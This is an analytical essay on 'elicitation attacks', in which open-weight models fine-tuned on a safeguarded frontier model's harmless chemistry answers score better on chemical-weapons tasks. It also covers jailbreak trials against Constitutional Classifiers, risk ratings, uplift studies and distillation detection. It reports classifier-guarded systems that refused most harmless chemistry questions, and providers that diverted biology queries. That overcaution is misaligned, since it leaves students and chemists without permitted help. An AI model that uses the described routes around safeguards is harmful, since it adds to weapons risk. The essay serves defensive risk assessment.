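*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested elicitation in its usual sense of drawing out what a model can already do. The researchers gave models hidden capabilities that a password would reveal, so they knew there was something to find. With Llama and chemical weapons, nobody knows whether the training brought out chemistry the model already knew or taught it new chemistry, so calling the attack "elicitation" assumes the former.

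If Llama had the knowledge all along, other kinds of training might bring it out too, and keeping Claude's answers away from attackers would achieve less. If the knowledge came from Claude, attackers need the frontier model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one requires more information. They also explain that ordinary test scores cannot establish whether an ability was latent or missing, because in both cases the scores can be equally poor before fine-tuning and rise afterward.

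Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, suggest calling it elicitation when training makes a model more likely to do something it could already do within a realistic number of attempts, and creation when training enables it to do something that was practically out of reach. By this definition, fine-tuning can do either. It is more likely to create an ability when the training examples come from a stronger model, as they do in this attack.

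There is considerable evidence that fine-tuning mostly builds on what a model learned in pre-training, the long first stage of training on enormous amounts of text. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learned new facts from fine-tuning much more slowly than they learned examples consistent with what they already knew. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could achieve up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. A change that small can hardly hold much new knowledge. The attack's design also supports this, because Claude's answers were about harmless subjects. Any weapons-specific details in Llama's improved answers must therefore have come from its pre-training or from applying general chemistry to a new case.

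But fine-tuning can also add knowledge. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) taught a teacher model invented facts, which were random number tables that a student model could not work out for itself. Whether the student then learned these facts depended on the mathematical objective used in training. Under one widely used objective, students on average answered only 13 percent of simple questions about the new facts correctly, although they became much better at combining facts they already knew. Under another, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, the two models tested answered about 54 and 93 percent correctly. However, the training questions in this experiment asked about the new facts. The chemistry study trained on harmless material and tested on something else, so Claude may have taught Llama some general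 chemistry but did not teach it the test answers.

Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by letting models attempt each problem many times. A model that occasionally finds the right answer has the ability but uses it unreliably, while one that never finds it probably lacks the ability. They compared a small mathematics model with two versions of it that had learned from stronger models. One had trained on a very large collection of answers, which probably contained new mathematics, and the other only on problems that the original could already solve at least occasionally. Both were more accurate than the original on a single attempt. With 256 attempts at each problem from a 2025 competition, the version trained on the large collection solved 70.0 percent and the original 56.7 percent, while the other version no longer had an advantage over the original. Kim and colleagues conclude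 that learning from a stronger model extends what a model can do only when it brings in new knowledge. The version trained on the large collection also had far more training, so the comparison does not completely isolate knowledge as the cause.

Llama's larger gains from stronger teachers could mean that it was learning new chemistry, since any competent teacher might have been enough to get it to use what it already knew. But stronger teachers may also be better at drawing out existing knowledge. Kim and colleagues also studied a version of the same mathematics model that other researchers had improved by trial and error, rewarding it for correct answers without using a stronger model. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the original on the improved version's answers, its accuracy on new problems rose from 62.6 to 74.2 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, though, the original and the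 improved version both solved about 97 percent. The original could already find nearly all the right answers, and good examples helped it find them more often.

This result also limits what the chemistry controls can show. The same mathematics model had gained almost nothing from training on its own answers, so Llama's failure to improve by self-training does not prove that it lacked the knowledge. The textbook control is also inconclusive, since Llama may have gained nothing from the textbooks because it already knew their contents, or because running text was the wrong format for learning to answer questions.

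Most of the specific facts probably came from Llama itself, while training on Claude's answers improved how it selected, combined and presented them, and perhaps added some new general chemistry. This would fit the uneven effect of extra data, since performance might level off sooner on a task that mainly requires existing knowledge than on one that requires new knowledge. But this explanation is only a guess, and calling the attack "elicitation" implies more confidence than the evidence supports.

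Researchers could learn more by giving the original Llama many attempts at each task, but this is harder in chemistry than in mathematics, where anyone can compare an answer with the correct one. A cleaner test would start with an open model whose pre-training data were known to contain none of the relevant chemistry. If that model improved as much as Llama did, most of the knowledge must have come from the frontier model's answers, whereas little improvement would mean that the attack probably depends on chemistry the open model learned in pre-training.

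## What the frontier models' safeguards did and did not prevent

Claude's answers improved Llama without breaking any of the rules Claude was trained to follow. Output-level safeguards are meant only to keep any single exchange from giving a user dangerous information. In the main experiment, the only safeguard of this kind was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal training. Anthropic had also developed a stronger one, Constitutional Classifiers, which Kaunismaa and colleagues tested the attack against separately.

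### What Constitutional Classifiers promise

The "constitution" lists, in ordinary language, what a model may and may not help with. The 2025 version, for example, allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but prohibited help with acquiring restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. Anthropic used a language model to write many examples of allowed and prohibited questions and answers, then trained two classifiers on them. One checked the user's request, and the other scored Claude's answer as it was being written and could stop it partway through.

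Anthropic aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that defeat the safeguards on nearly all the questions in a field, rather than to block every harmful sentence. It reasoned that an AI system must meet three conditions to help a non-expert significantly towards a weapon. Its information must be reliably accurate, because the person can't check it. It must help with the great majority of their questions, and its answers must be detailed and specific. A trick that works on only one question gives the person little of what they need.

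According to Anthropic, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break an early prototype of its classifiers. Some extracted part of the harmful information, but none found a universal jailbreak, one that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic then built a less restrictive version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, where it cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. This version added 23.7 percent to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In a public trial in February 2025, the classifiers held for five days. By the end of the seventh day, four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

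In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described a successor. A detector that needs very little computation screens every exchange using the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. It passes about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a more computationally demanding classifier that evaluates the question and answer together. The system adds about 1 percent to the computation required. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

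Both improvements are real, but the headline comparisons somewhat overstate them. Anthropic presents the new system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. But a version of the older design that Anthropic rebuilt for comparison refused only 0.073 percent of requests, so much of the drop did not depend on the new design. The 695,000 attempts on that rebuilt version turned up 13 serious vulnerabilities. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on the new system would have turned up about four. They turned up one, which is encouraging but could be luck. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

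### Why the attack does not need a dangerous answer

Even when a model refuses harmful requests, its harmless chemistry answers can pass on general skills that are also useful for harmful work, much as a driving instructor who refuses to teach getaway driving still teaches steering, braking and judging a gap in traffic. A pupil who later drives a getaway car will use all three, even though no single lesson was improper.

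A more accurate classifier would not solve this problem. Kaunismaa and colleagues screened the training material for their main experiment and dropped anything that an AI model rated as directly useful for weapons. If those ratings were right, even a perfect filter for dangerous content would have let the remaining material through. Judging the question and answer together helps against disguised requests, but this attack does not need to disguise its requests.

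Jailbreaks also tend to make a model's answers worse, so safeguards have some value even when they fail. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent of the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, but only 49 percent under one jailbreak and 32.3 percent under another. Someone running an elicitation attack avoids this loss because they can ask the frontier model their questions openly. However, some of the ability is lost when they try to pass it on to a weaker model.

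### Harmful and harmless training data compared

Kaunismaa and colleagues measured how much capability an attacker loses by being limited to harmless answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on two sets of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one about chemical weapons and the other about harmless chemistry. They kept the subjects of the eight test tasks out of the harmful set so that Llama could not do well simply by memorising answers.

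In the anchored comparison, training on harmful answers recovered 50.9 percent of the performance gap and training on harmless ones recovered 33.7 percent. Restricting training to harmless answers therefore removed about a third of the effect (17.2 of 50.9 points). The harmless result has a standard error of 3.6 points. If the harmful result is about as precise, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

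The 33.7 percent comes from a different experiment than the 38.8 percent reported for the same pair of models in the main results. For the 33.7 percent experiment, the researchers used another set of harmless answers, produced in much the same way as the harmful set, so this is the right figure to compare with 50.9 percent. Comparing 50.9 with 38.8 would mix the effect of harmful content with other differences between the training sets, and would put the reduction at only 24 percent.

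The figure of "a third" compares only two ways of training an open model, so it does not measure the total value of the safeguards. If Claude had no safeguards, an attacker would have little reason to train a model. They could ask Claude the weapons questions directly and, by the definition of the scale, get 100 percent of its performance. An attacker who instead has to use an open model that has recovered 33.7 percent of the gap loses about two thirds by comparison.

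This more favourable figure assumes that the safeguards withstand jailbreaks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal training did not, as the researchers had to jailbreak the model to measure the performance that counts as 100 percent. The assumption is more reasonable for a model with classifiers, though the public trial showed that classifiers could fail too.

Neither fraction measures how capable the resulting model is in absolute terms, so the comparison across model generations matters more. Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus recovered 71.1 percent of the gap, while harmful answers from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 50.9 percent. Kaunismaa and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet as having been state of the art less than a year earlier. Less than a year of progress in frontier models therefore helped the attacker more than the restriction to harmless answers had set them back.

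The restriction may matter just as much for newer models. The paper reports no run with harmful answers from Claude 4 Opus, and such a run might have done better still. If the restriction still removed a third of the effect, harmful answers from that model would have recovered about 107 percent of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even if that fraction holds, defenders face a growing problem because the total effect keeps growing, and the remaining two-thirds grows with it.

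### What broad blocking cost ordinary chemists

Kaunismaa and colleagues also ran the attack against the classifier-guarded system from Anthropic's 2025 demonstration and obtained similar uplift, even though that system refused 99.92 percent of the study's ordinary questions about making harmless chemicals. Anthropic's researchers had reported that it refused 26.05 percent of the chemistry questions in GPQA.

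A student, a teacher or an industrial chemist would have found a system that refused so many harmless requests close to useless for practical chemistry. The refusals also did not protect against this attack. A high refusal rate shows only how much a system blocks, and the harmless requests it blocks may not be the ones that would help an attacker.

Anthropic built the demonstration to challenge jailbreakers on chemical weapons, so its refusal rate is weak evidence about the classifiers on Anthropic's current commercial models. The paper also reports no test of the attack against the January 2026 version. That version has a low overall refusal rate, but it could still refuse many ordinary chemistry questions. Suppose that one request in 2,000 asks how to make a chemical for an ordinary purpose. A classifier that refused all of those requests and nothing else would have a refusal rate of 0.05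 percent. There is no evidence that the 2026 system does this, but an average over all users, most of whom never ask about chemistry, cannot rule it out. A published refusal rate for chemistry questions alone would show whether it does. Anthropic reports that its internal detector, when tested on its own, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Anthropic has been fairly open about a similar drawback in biology. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model instead of refusing them. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published that August, Anthropic explained that its classifier also blocks requests that are very likely harmless, as a "safety margin", because harmful and legitimate research can look alike. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe permitted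 uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut diverted biology requests by about 85 percent. Most of the benefit went to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers gained much less.

Reducing a classifier's false alarms helps honest users, and it probably makes jailbreaking no easier if the classifier still recognises dangerous requests. But it does nothing to stop an elicitation attack and may help it slightly, because each false alarm removed makes another harmless answer available to someone collecting such answers to train a model. A provider will have trouble using the same classifier both to avoid false alarms and to protect against elicitation attacks.

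### Did the safeguards fail?

Kaunismaa and colleagues write that "even robustly safeguarded models" can help draw out harmful capabilities in open ones. Claude's answers made open models better at weapons tasks, and the classifiers did not prevent it. If safeguards are meant to keep a frontier model from contributing to anyone's chemical weapons capability, these failed at least in part.

But when Anthropic first deployed these protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that they were "narrowly focused" on weapons-related tasks. ("ASL-3" is the company's name for a tier of stricter safety measures.) In particular, they were meant to stop the model from helping with long, end-to-end weapons projects beyond what was already possible without language models. Teaching ordinary chemistry was never forbidden, and the constitution expressly allowed some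 of it. On this reading, the classifiers did roughly what Anthropic built them to do, and the elicitation attack used an area they did not cover.

The second reading describes the classifiers more accurately, but it is harder to say whether doing that narrow job still reduces risk as much as Anthropic hoped. Anthropic had argued that preventing universal jailbreaks would significantly reduce real-world risk, because these jailbreaks give non-experts the three things they need. That argument is weaker if an attacker can get the same things from an open model trained on harmless answers.

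The study's fine-tuned Llama had no refusals to get around, so it would attempt nearly any question, and its answers were more detailed than before fine-tuning. But it was not reliably accurate. In the main experiment, it remained well short of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also made mistakes, and a non-expert could not easily have told which steps were wrong. Someone who had broken Claude's safeguards outright would have been better off, so there was still good reason to prevent that. This advantage shrinks, however, as frontier models' outputs become better training data for open models.

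It would therefore be a mistake to treat a good result against jailbreaks as proof that a frontier model adds nothing to the danger. Other companies could make this mistake too, since some have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When Anthropic started diverting most chemistry questions to a weaker model in June 2026, it wrote that it was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow selection of weapons-related queries was enough. It cited the threat from well-resourced attackers and its models' growing ability to do real scientific work, but did not list elicitation attacks as a reason.

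## What the result says about the real danger of chemical weapons

Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that open-weight models write better answers about chemical weapons after training on harmless material. Their study scored only written answers, so it provides little direct evidence on whether this puts anyone in more danger.

### From written instructions to a weapon

Someone who wants to use a chemical weapon needs much more than instructions. Many of the materials are hard to get. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons in almost every country and opens facilities that handle the most sensitive chemicals to international inspectors. An attacker also needs practical skill, including tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and rarely write down. The work can kill or injure whoever does it, and an accident may alert the police. To harm many people, the attacker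 must also find a way to expose them to the finished weapon.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, a lot of money and its own production building. When it released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, it killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but its leaders had prepared to kill far more. Iraq's armed forces killed thousands of people with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, but they had a state's factories and aircraft. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons as rare so far, with limited casualties.

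But Aum Shinrikyo had no AI model to consult, so its difficulties may be a poor guide to what a similar group could do now. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case is a good reason not to treat hands-on skill as an impassable barrier. It is weaker evidence of how often people get past that barrier to make chemical weapons, because he made an explosive and one success doesn't show how many others failed.

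An attacker has to succeed at every stage, which limits how much better instructions can help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 20 percent chance of finding sound instructions, a 10 percent chance of getting the materials, a 20 percent chance of doing the work properly and a 25 percent chance of delivering the result. Multiplied together, these give a 0.1 percent chance of getting through all four stages. A model that doubles the first figure doubles the overall chance, but only to 0.2 percent. If its advice also raised the chances of doing the work and delivering the result by half each, the overall chance would be 0.45 percent. The study's tasks covered safety and weaponization as well as synthesis, so a model's advice might well help at more than one stage, though nobody has measured by how much.

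The study could also understate the danger, because its scores are for written answers, whereas a real user would ask more questions when something went wrong. Anthropic expects that a non-expert attempting a biological weapon would need dozens of exchanges with a model over weeks or months. An open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer can provide those without anyone noticing, though its advice on a failed step would still be limited by its knowledge of chemistry.

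Anthropic has had similar trouble interpreting tests of its own models. In the February report, it writes that strong test results don't easily show how much Claude would help someone with a complex project lasting months. It doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, and its tests have to use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. The first two reasons also apply to the January study, but the third doesn't, because that study's tasks involved actual weapons.

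### Who would benefit

States with weapons programmes have their own expert chemists and would gain little from a fine-tuned Llama. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain active offensive chemical and biological programmes. A lone attacker with no training would learn more from the model but would still face all the other barriers. The help would probably matter most to people in between, such as a small group with some money and scientific education that lacks a particular piece of expertise.

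There is little public evidence that such groups are trying this. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes seven areas of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The areas include biological misuse, conventional weapons development and distillation, but chemical weapons have no category of their own. This is only slightly reassuring, because Anthropic can see what people ask Claude but not what they do with open-weight models.

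### Why Anthropic worries more about biology

In the February report, Anthropic called its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It prioritized biological agents that could start a pandemic. A pathogen can spread on its own after a single release. Chemical attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to catch them along the way.

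A pandemic can do so much damage that even a small chance of one has a high expected cost. The report quotes an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, including harm to health. A one percent yearly chance of another loss that large amounts to an expected cost of $160 billion a year, far more than any plausible estimate for a single chemical attack by a small group.

This is a good argument for putting biology first, but the rating offers less reassurance about chemistry than it may seem to. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as the destabilisation of global systems. An attack like the one in Tokyo would fall far below that level, so a model could make such an attack somewhat more likely without changing the rating.

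The rating also rests on very little measurement of chemistry. A table in the report summarises evidence on the "chemical and biological weapons capabilities" of two Claude models, but all five rows concern biology: a bioweapon planning trial, interviews by biosecurity experts, two sets of virology tests and a set of general laboratory biology questions. Anthropic may have tested chemistry elsewhere, but in this report its low ranking of chemical weapons depends mainly on the argument about scale. That argument seems sound but doesn't show how much Claude helps with chemical weapons.

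Anthropic also briefly considered an attacker who asks about "seemingly benign topics" and uses the answers in weapons work. It judged this unlikely to give significant help, because it had designed its classifiers to limit such tactics. The January study casts some doubt on that reasoning, since Kaunismaa and colleagues obtained similar uplift from a system guarded by an earlier version of the classifiers. However, Anthropic was describing a person who learns from Claude's answers, and a person can absorb far fewer of them than a model in training. One other route around the safeguards is redacted in the published report, so Anthropic may have addressed elicitation attacks there.

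### The August correction

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) revised the February judgement. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company had discovered that its classifiers did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so nobody could find the affected conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

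Anthropic then had a Claude model read everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. But it concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely to exist, and it raised its rating for February from very low to low.

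In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says the August rating for these weapons is low but not negligible, which he finds reasonable for now. He thinks the discovery of the gap should make people worry mainly about gaps nobody has found yet.

Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less sure that its safeguards were running everywhere, not because it had found chemical weapons easier to make than it had thought or changed its mind about elicitation attacks. The original rating relied heavily on those safeguards. Elicitation attacks also make the safeguards a weaker basis for the rating, because the attacks work even where the classifiers run as intended.

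### The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds to decide how dangerous a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons is. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon of either kind and use it. A model reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity now holds back the development of novel weapons, which could be much more destructive.

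Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2. Anthropic made this judgement "with some uncertainty". It released the next version, 5.2, on 9 November 2026 and again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

The models in the January study were probably well below even CB-1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the study's usual point of comparison, is older and less capable than Claude Sonnet 4. In February, Anthropic still kept Sonnet 4 under its lighter protections because it judged that such models could give attackers little help "even if fully accessible to them". If that is right, an open-weight model that closed the entire gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would still add little to catastrophic risk. Llama closed about 71 percent of that gap on average, even with Claude Opus 4 as its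 teacher.

Anthropic describes its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution that it took because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. So the study's strongest teacher was near the level of concern, but its best student was not. This comparison is limited because Anthropic's evidence came mostly from biology, and a model could be more dangerous in chemistry than its biology scores suggest.

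Outside critics have mostly accepted Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 but questioned how it got there. One complaint concerns the threshold, which Anthropic changed in 2026 from AI that could "significantly help" people develop novel weapons to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic's models might well have met the old threshold. The Next Web reports that, according to the August document, they may give the relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

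Such a change is defensible because "significantly help" is vague, and a good library could arguably qualify. But a company invites suspicion when it rewrites a threshold as its models approach it. Mowshowitz accepts the replacement of experts as a reasonable main scenario but objects to considering only that scenario. He expects companies to redefine a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks the bar for changing the rules should be much higher. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, had not requested an outside review of the August report, though it could have.

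Mowshowitz also criticises the arithmetic behind Anthropic's rating for novel weapons. The August report gives each threat actor a 1 to 10 percent chance of attempting such a weapon, each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and each success a 5 to 20 percent chance of leading to use within a decade. Multiplied together, the highest figures give 1 in 500 per actor and the lowest give 1 in 200,000. With ten such actors, these figures would produce the report's overall range for a decade, from 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, particularly the chance of accidental release, and points out that Anthropic believes secret weapons programmes are already running.

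Small disagreements at each step add up to a large one, as the 400-fold range shows. The calculation covers weapons worse than COVID-19, so it does not directly apply to known chemical weapons. But any estimate of the danger from an elicitation attack would need a similar chain of guesses, and the January study could improve only one of them.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that the newest model falls short of CB-2. He cites Anthropic's trials, in which teams worked with the model on research problems. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model exaggerated how new its ideas were and made subtle errors of judgement. Yet graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier Claude model. Mowshowitz asks what result would have counted as crossing the threshold,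 and doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### What trials with people can show

A text score rates a model's written answer. It doesn't measure whether a person would have asked the right question, noticed a mistake in one of the steps, or quickly found the same information online. A human uplift trial can address all three, because it compares what people achieve with and without the model.

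In one such trial, Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25 percent, people using Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent, and people using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, or 2.53 times the internet-only group's score.

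Anthropic had set 2.8 times the internet group's score as the threshold for stricter protections. The result for Opus 4 had a margin of error of 13 percentage points either way. If the internet group's score is treated as exact, Opus 4's result could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0 times that score, so the trial could not establish whether the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic applied the stricter protections anyway.

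Participants who used Opus 4 scored two and a half times as high as those who didn't, but all of them made critical errors in their plans. The fine-tuned Llama's answers could all have serious flaws too, whatever their scores, since the AI judge in the January study missed many serious mistakes.

Mowshowitz makes a related point about what such trials should measure. The August report cites a study of 2025 models that found 1.42-fold uplift, and he is not very worried by a number like that, since AI speeds up nearly all mental work. He worries more about people doing something they could not otherwise have done at all. A ratio doesn't show whether AI helped someone who was already dangerous finish in seven weeks instead of ten, or created a new threat by helping someone finish who would otherwise have given up.

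Even Anthropic's trial stopped at a written plan, and it concerned biology, as most of this research does. Trials are also slow and expensive. Anthropic said in February that it reserves them for models below the frontier, where it needs to decide which protections apply, and that it had not repeated this one for Claude Opus 4.6. This makes sense for a company that will protect its strongest models in any case, but it means that outsiders get less evidence from trials with people about the most capable models than about weaker ones.

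The most useful trial of the elicitation attack would compare three groups of novices attempting harmless but demanding laboratory chemistry under supervision. One group would have the internet, one the original open-weight model, and one the fine-tuned version. Comparing the first two groups would show how much open models already help, and comparing the last two would show how much the attack adds. No published trial of this kind appears to exist.

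### What better open models change

All the open-weight models in the January study are now old, and according to Raschka's comparison, the best current open-weight model is only about three months behind the closed models. The attack may matter less as a result, because an attacker can download a strong model and skip the extra training, or it may matter more, because both the student and the teacher are now stronger.

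Some simple arithmetic shows that both can be true. If r is the performance gap recovered and the teacher sets the top of the scale, rearranging the earlier formula gives

F = W + r(S − W)

In the invented example used earlier, r was 40 percent, and a teacher at 70 raised an open model from 20 to 40. With the same r, a later open model at 60 and a teacher at 80 would give F = 68. The attack would add only 8 points instead of 20, but the resulting model would be far more capable. At this value of r, ten extra points for the open model raise the final score by six, whereas ten extra points for the teacher raise it by four. Progress in open models would therefore contribute more to the final level than equal progress in frontier models.

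Whether the 8 points matter depends on the score at which serious danger begins. If that score is 50, the newer open model is already above it and the attack hardly changes the danger. If it is 65, the attack raises the model above it. If it is 75, the model stays below it with or without the attack.

Anthropic's risk reports distinguish marginal risk from absolute risk. Marginal risk is what a company's systems add to the danger from everyone else's, and absolute risk is the level of risk if every developer had similar models and practices. When better open models narrow the gap with frontier models, the attack adds less marginal risk, even as the absolute risk rises. The attack also makes marginal risk harder to assign. When Claude's answers improve Llama, the added ability is in another company's model, and Anthropic could easily miss it by comparing Claude with an unaltered Llama.

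The three-month lag gives an idea of how much the attack might help today. If general ability improves steadily and the attack closes 40 percent of a 93-day gap, it saves an attacker about 37 days of waiting for the next open model. That would be a modest advantage for a project likely to take months. The estimate is crude because the gap in chemistry could be wider if open-weight developers deliberately leave dangerous knowledge out of their models, or narrower in practice if frontier providers divert chemistry questions to weaker models.

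The shrinking gap in general ability makes it more likely that the attack now adds less than it did in the study, while the overall danger from open models grows. But this is an inference from general ability, and the share of the gap that the attack closes may have changed too. A newer model might already use its chemistry knowledge well and have little left to gain, or it might learn more from the same answers. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with current models on both sides, and nobody appears to have published such a repeat.

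Biology is a larger gap in the evidence. Kaunismaa and colleagues leave open whether the attack would work there. Specific facts about pathogens may be harder for a model to learn from harmless answers than general skill at planning a synthesis. If the attack did work in biology, the worst outcome would be a pandemic rather than a chemical attack that has to be repeated many times.

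## What AI providers can do about it

To stop an elicitation attack, a frontier provider has to find the attacker among customers who ask almost the same questions for ordinary reasons. Kaunismaa and colleagues note in the conclusion of *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that the provider sees only harmless-looking prompts and answers. Reading each one more carefully will therefore not help much.

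The provider can instead study how an account or group of accounts uses the model over time, find out who its customers are, or give everyone weaker answers about chemistry without trying to tell attackers from chemists. Anthropic did some of each in 2026, but it mainly cited copying by rival companies and the danger of biological weapons as its reasons, not the January study.

### Patterns of use

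In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's outputs without permission. According to Anthropic, the companies generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, a little over 150,000, or about 1 percent.

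Many of the prompts looked harmless. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any business might want. But hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic lists heavy volume in a few areas, repetitive structure and content valuable for training as the hallmarks of this kind of copying. It used technical records of the requests to identify who was behind them. Some records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

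Anthropic has since built classifiers that look for such patterns across many accounts, and it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for customers.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Catching a campaign while it is running matters even more in an elicitation attack, because the attacker no longer needs the provider once it has the answers.

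Anthropic is the only source for most of these claims. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the company had not disclosed enough for its claims to be fully believable. He suspects that the companies mainly wanted Claude's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its answer, and that Anthropic could not fully protect these without making Claude less capable. If the companies were only paying for ordinary answers, he has little sympathy for providers who want governments to act. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the year before. That makes Anthropic's account more plausible, although OpenAI also has a commercial interest.

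Lambert's distinction is reasonable in a dispute between companies, but it does not apply well to weapons. Someone running an elicitation attack also collects ordinary answers, and the danger comes from how they use those answers afterwards.

### Why a weapon-seeker is harder to find

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax wanted to copy general abilities that they could sell. Anthropic says they targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, and does not mention chemistry or weapons in its account of the campaigns. They were large, known companies with staff, products and release dates, and Anthropic could check the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's public plans. An individual or small group trying to make a weapon would give Anthropic far less public information to check against, and would have no reason to copy everything Claude can do.

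The problem is worse when the accounts a provider is looking for are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 10 million accounts and a detector that catches 90 percent of the accounts it is meant to find and wrongly flags one honest account in 10,000. If 20,000 accounts belong to companies copying the model, the detector flags 18,000 of them and about 1,000 honest accounts, so roughly 95 percent of its flags are correct. If only ten accounts belong to people collecting chemistry answers for a weapon, it flags nine of them and still flags about 1,000 honest accounts, so fewer than 1 percent of its flags are correct.

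Pattern detection is more useful for deciding whom to investigate than for blocking people automatically, because a provider's staff could review a thousand accounts, but it would be unfair to close them all to stop nine. Honest users would still lose some privacy, especially those who ask many similar chemistry questions, such as publishers writing exercises, companies building teaching software and researchers testing AI models.

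The distillation campaigns could also affect chemical weapons risk indirectly. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, one of which was the best open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison. If a company trains an open-weight model on a frontier model's answers about chemistry, anyone who downloads it gets the benefit without running an attack. The effect of the campaigns Anthropic described was probably small, since training on answers from distant fields helped much less in the study. But a provider that prevents large-scale copying also reduces this risk.

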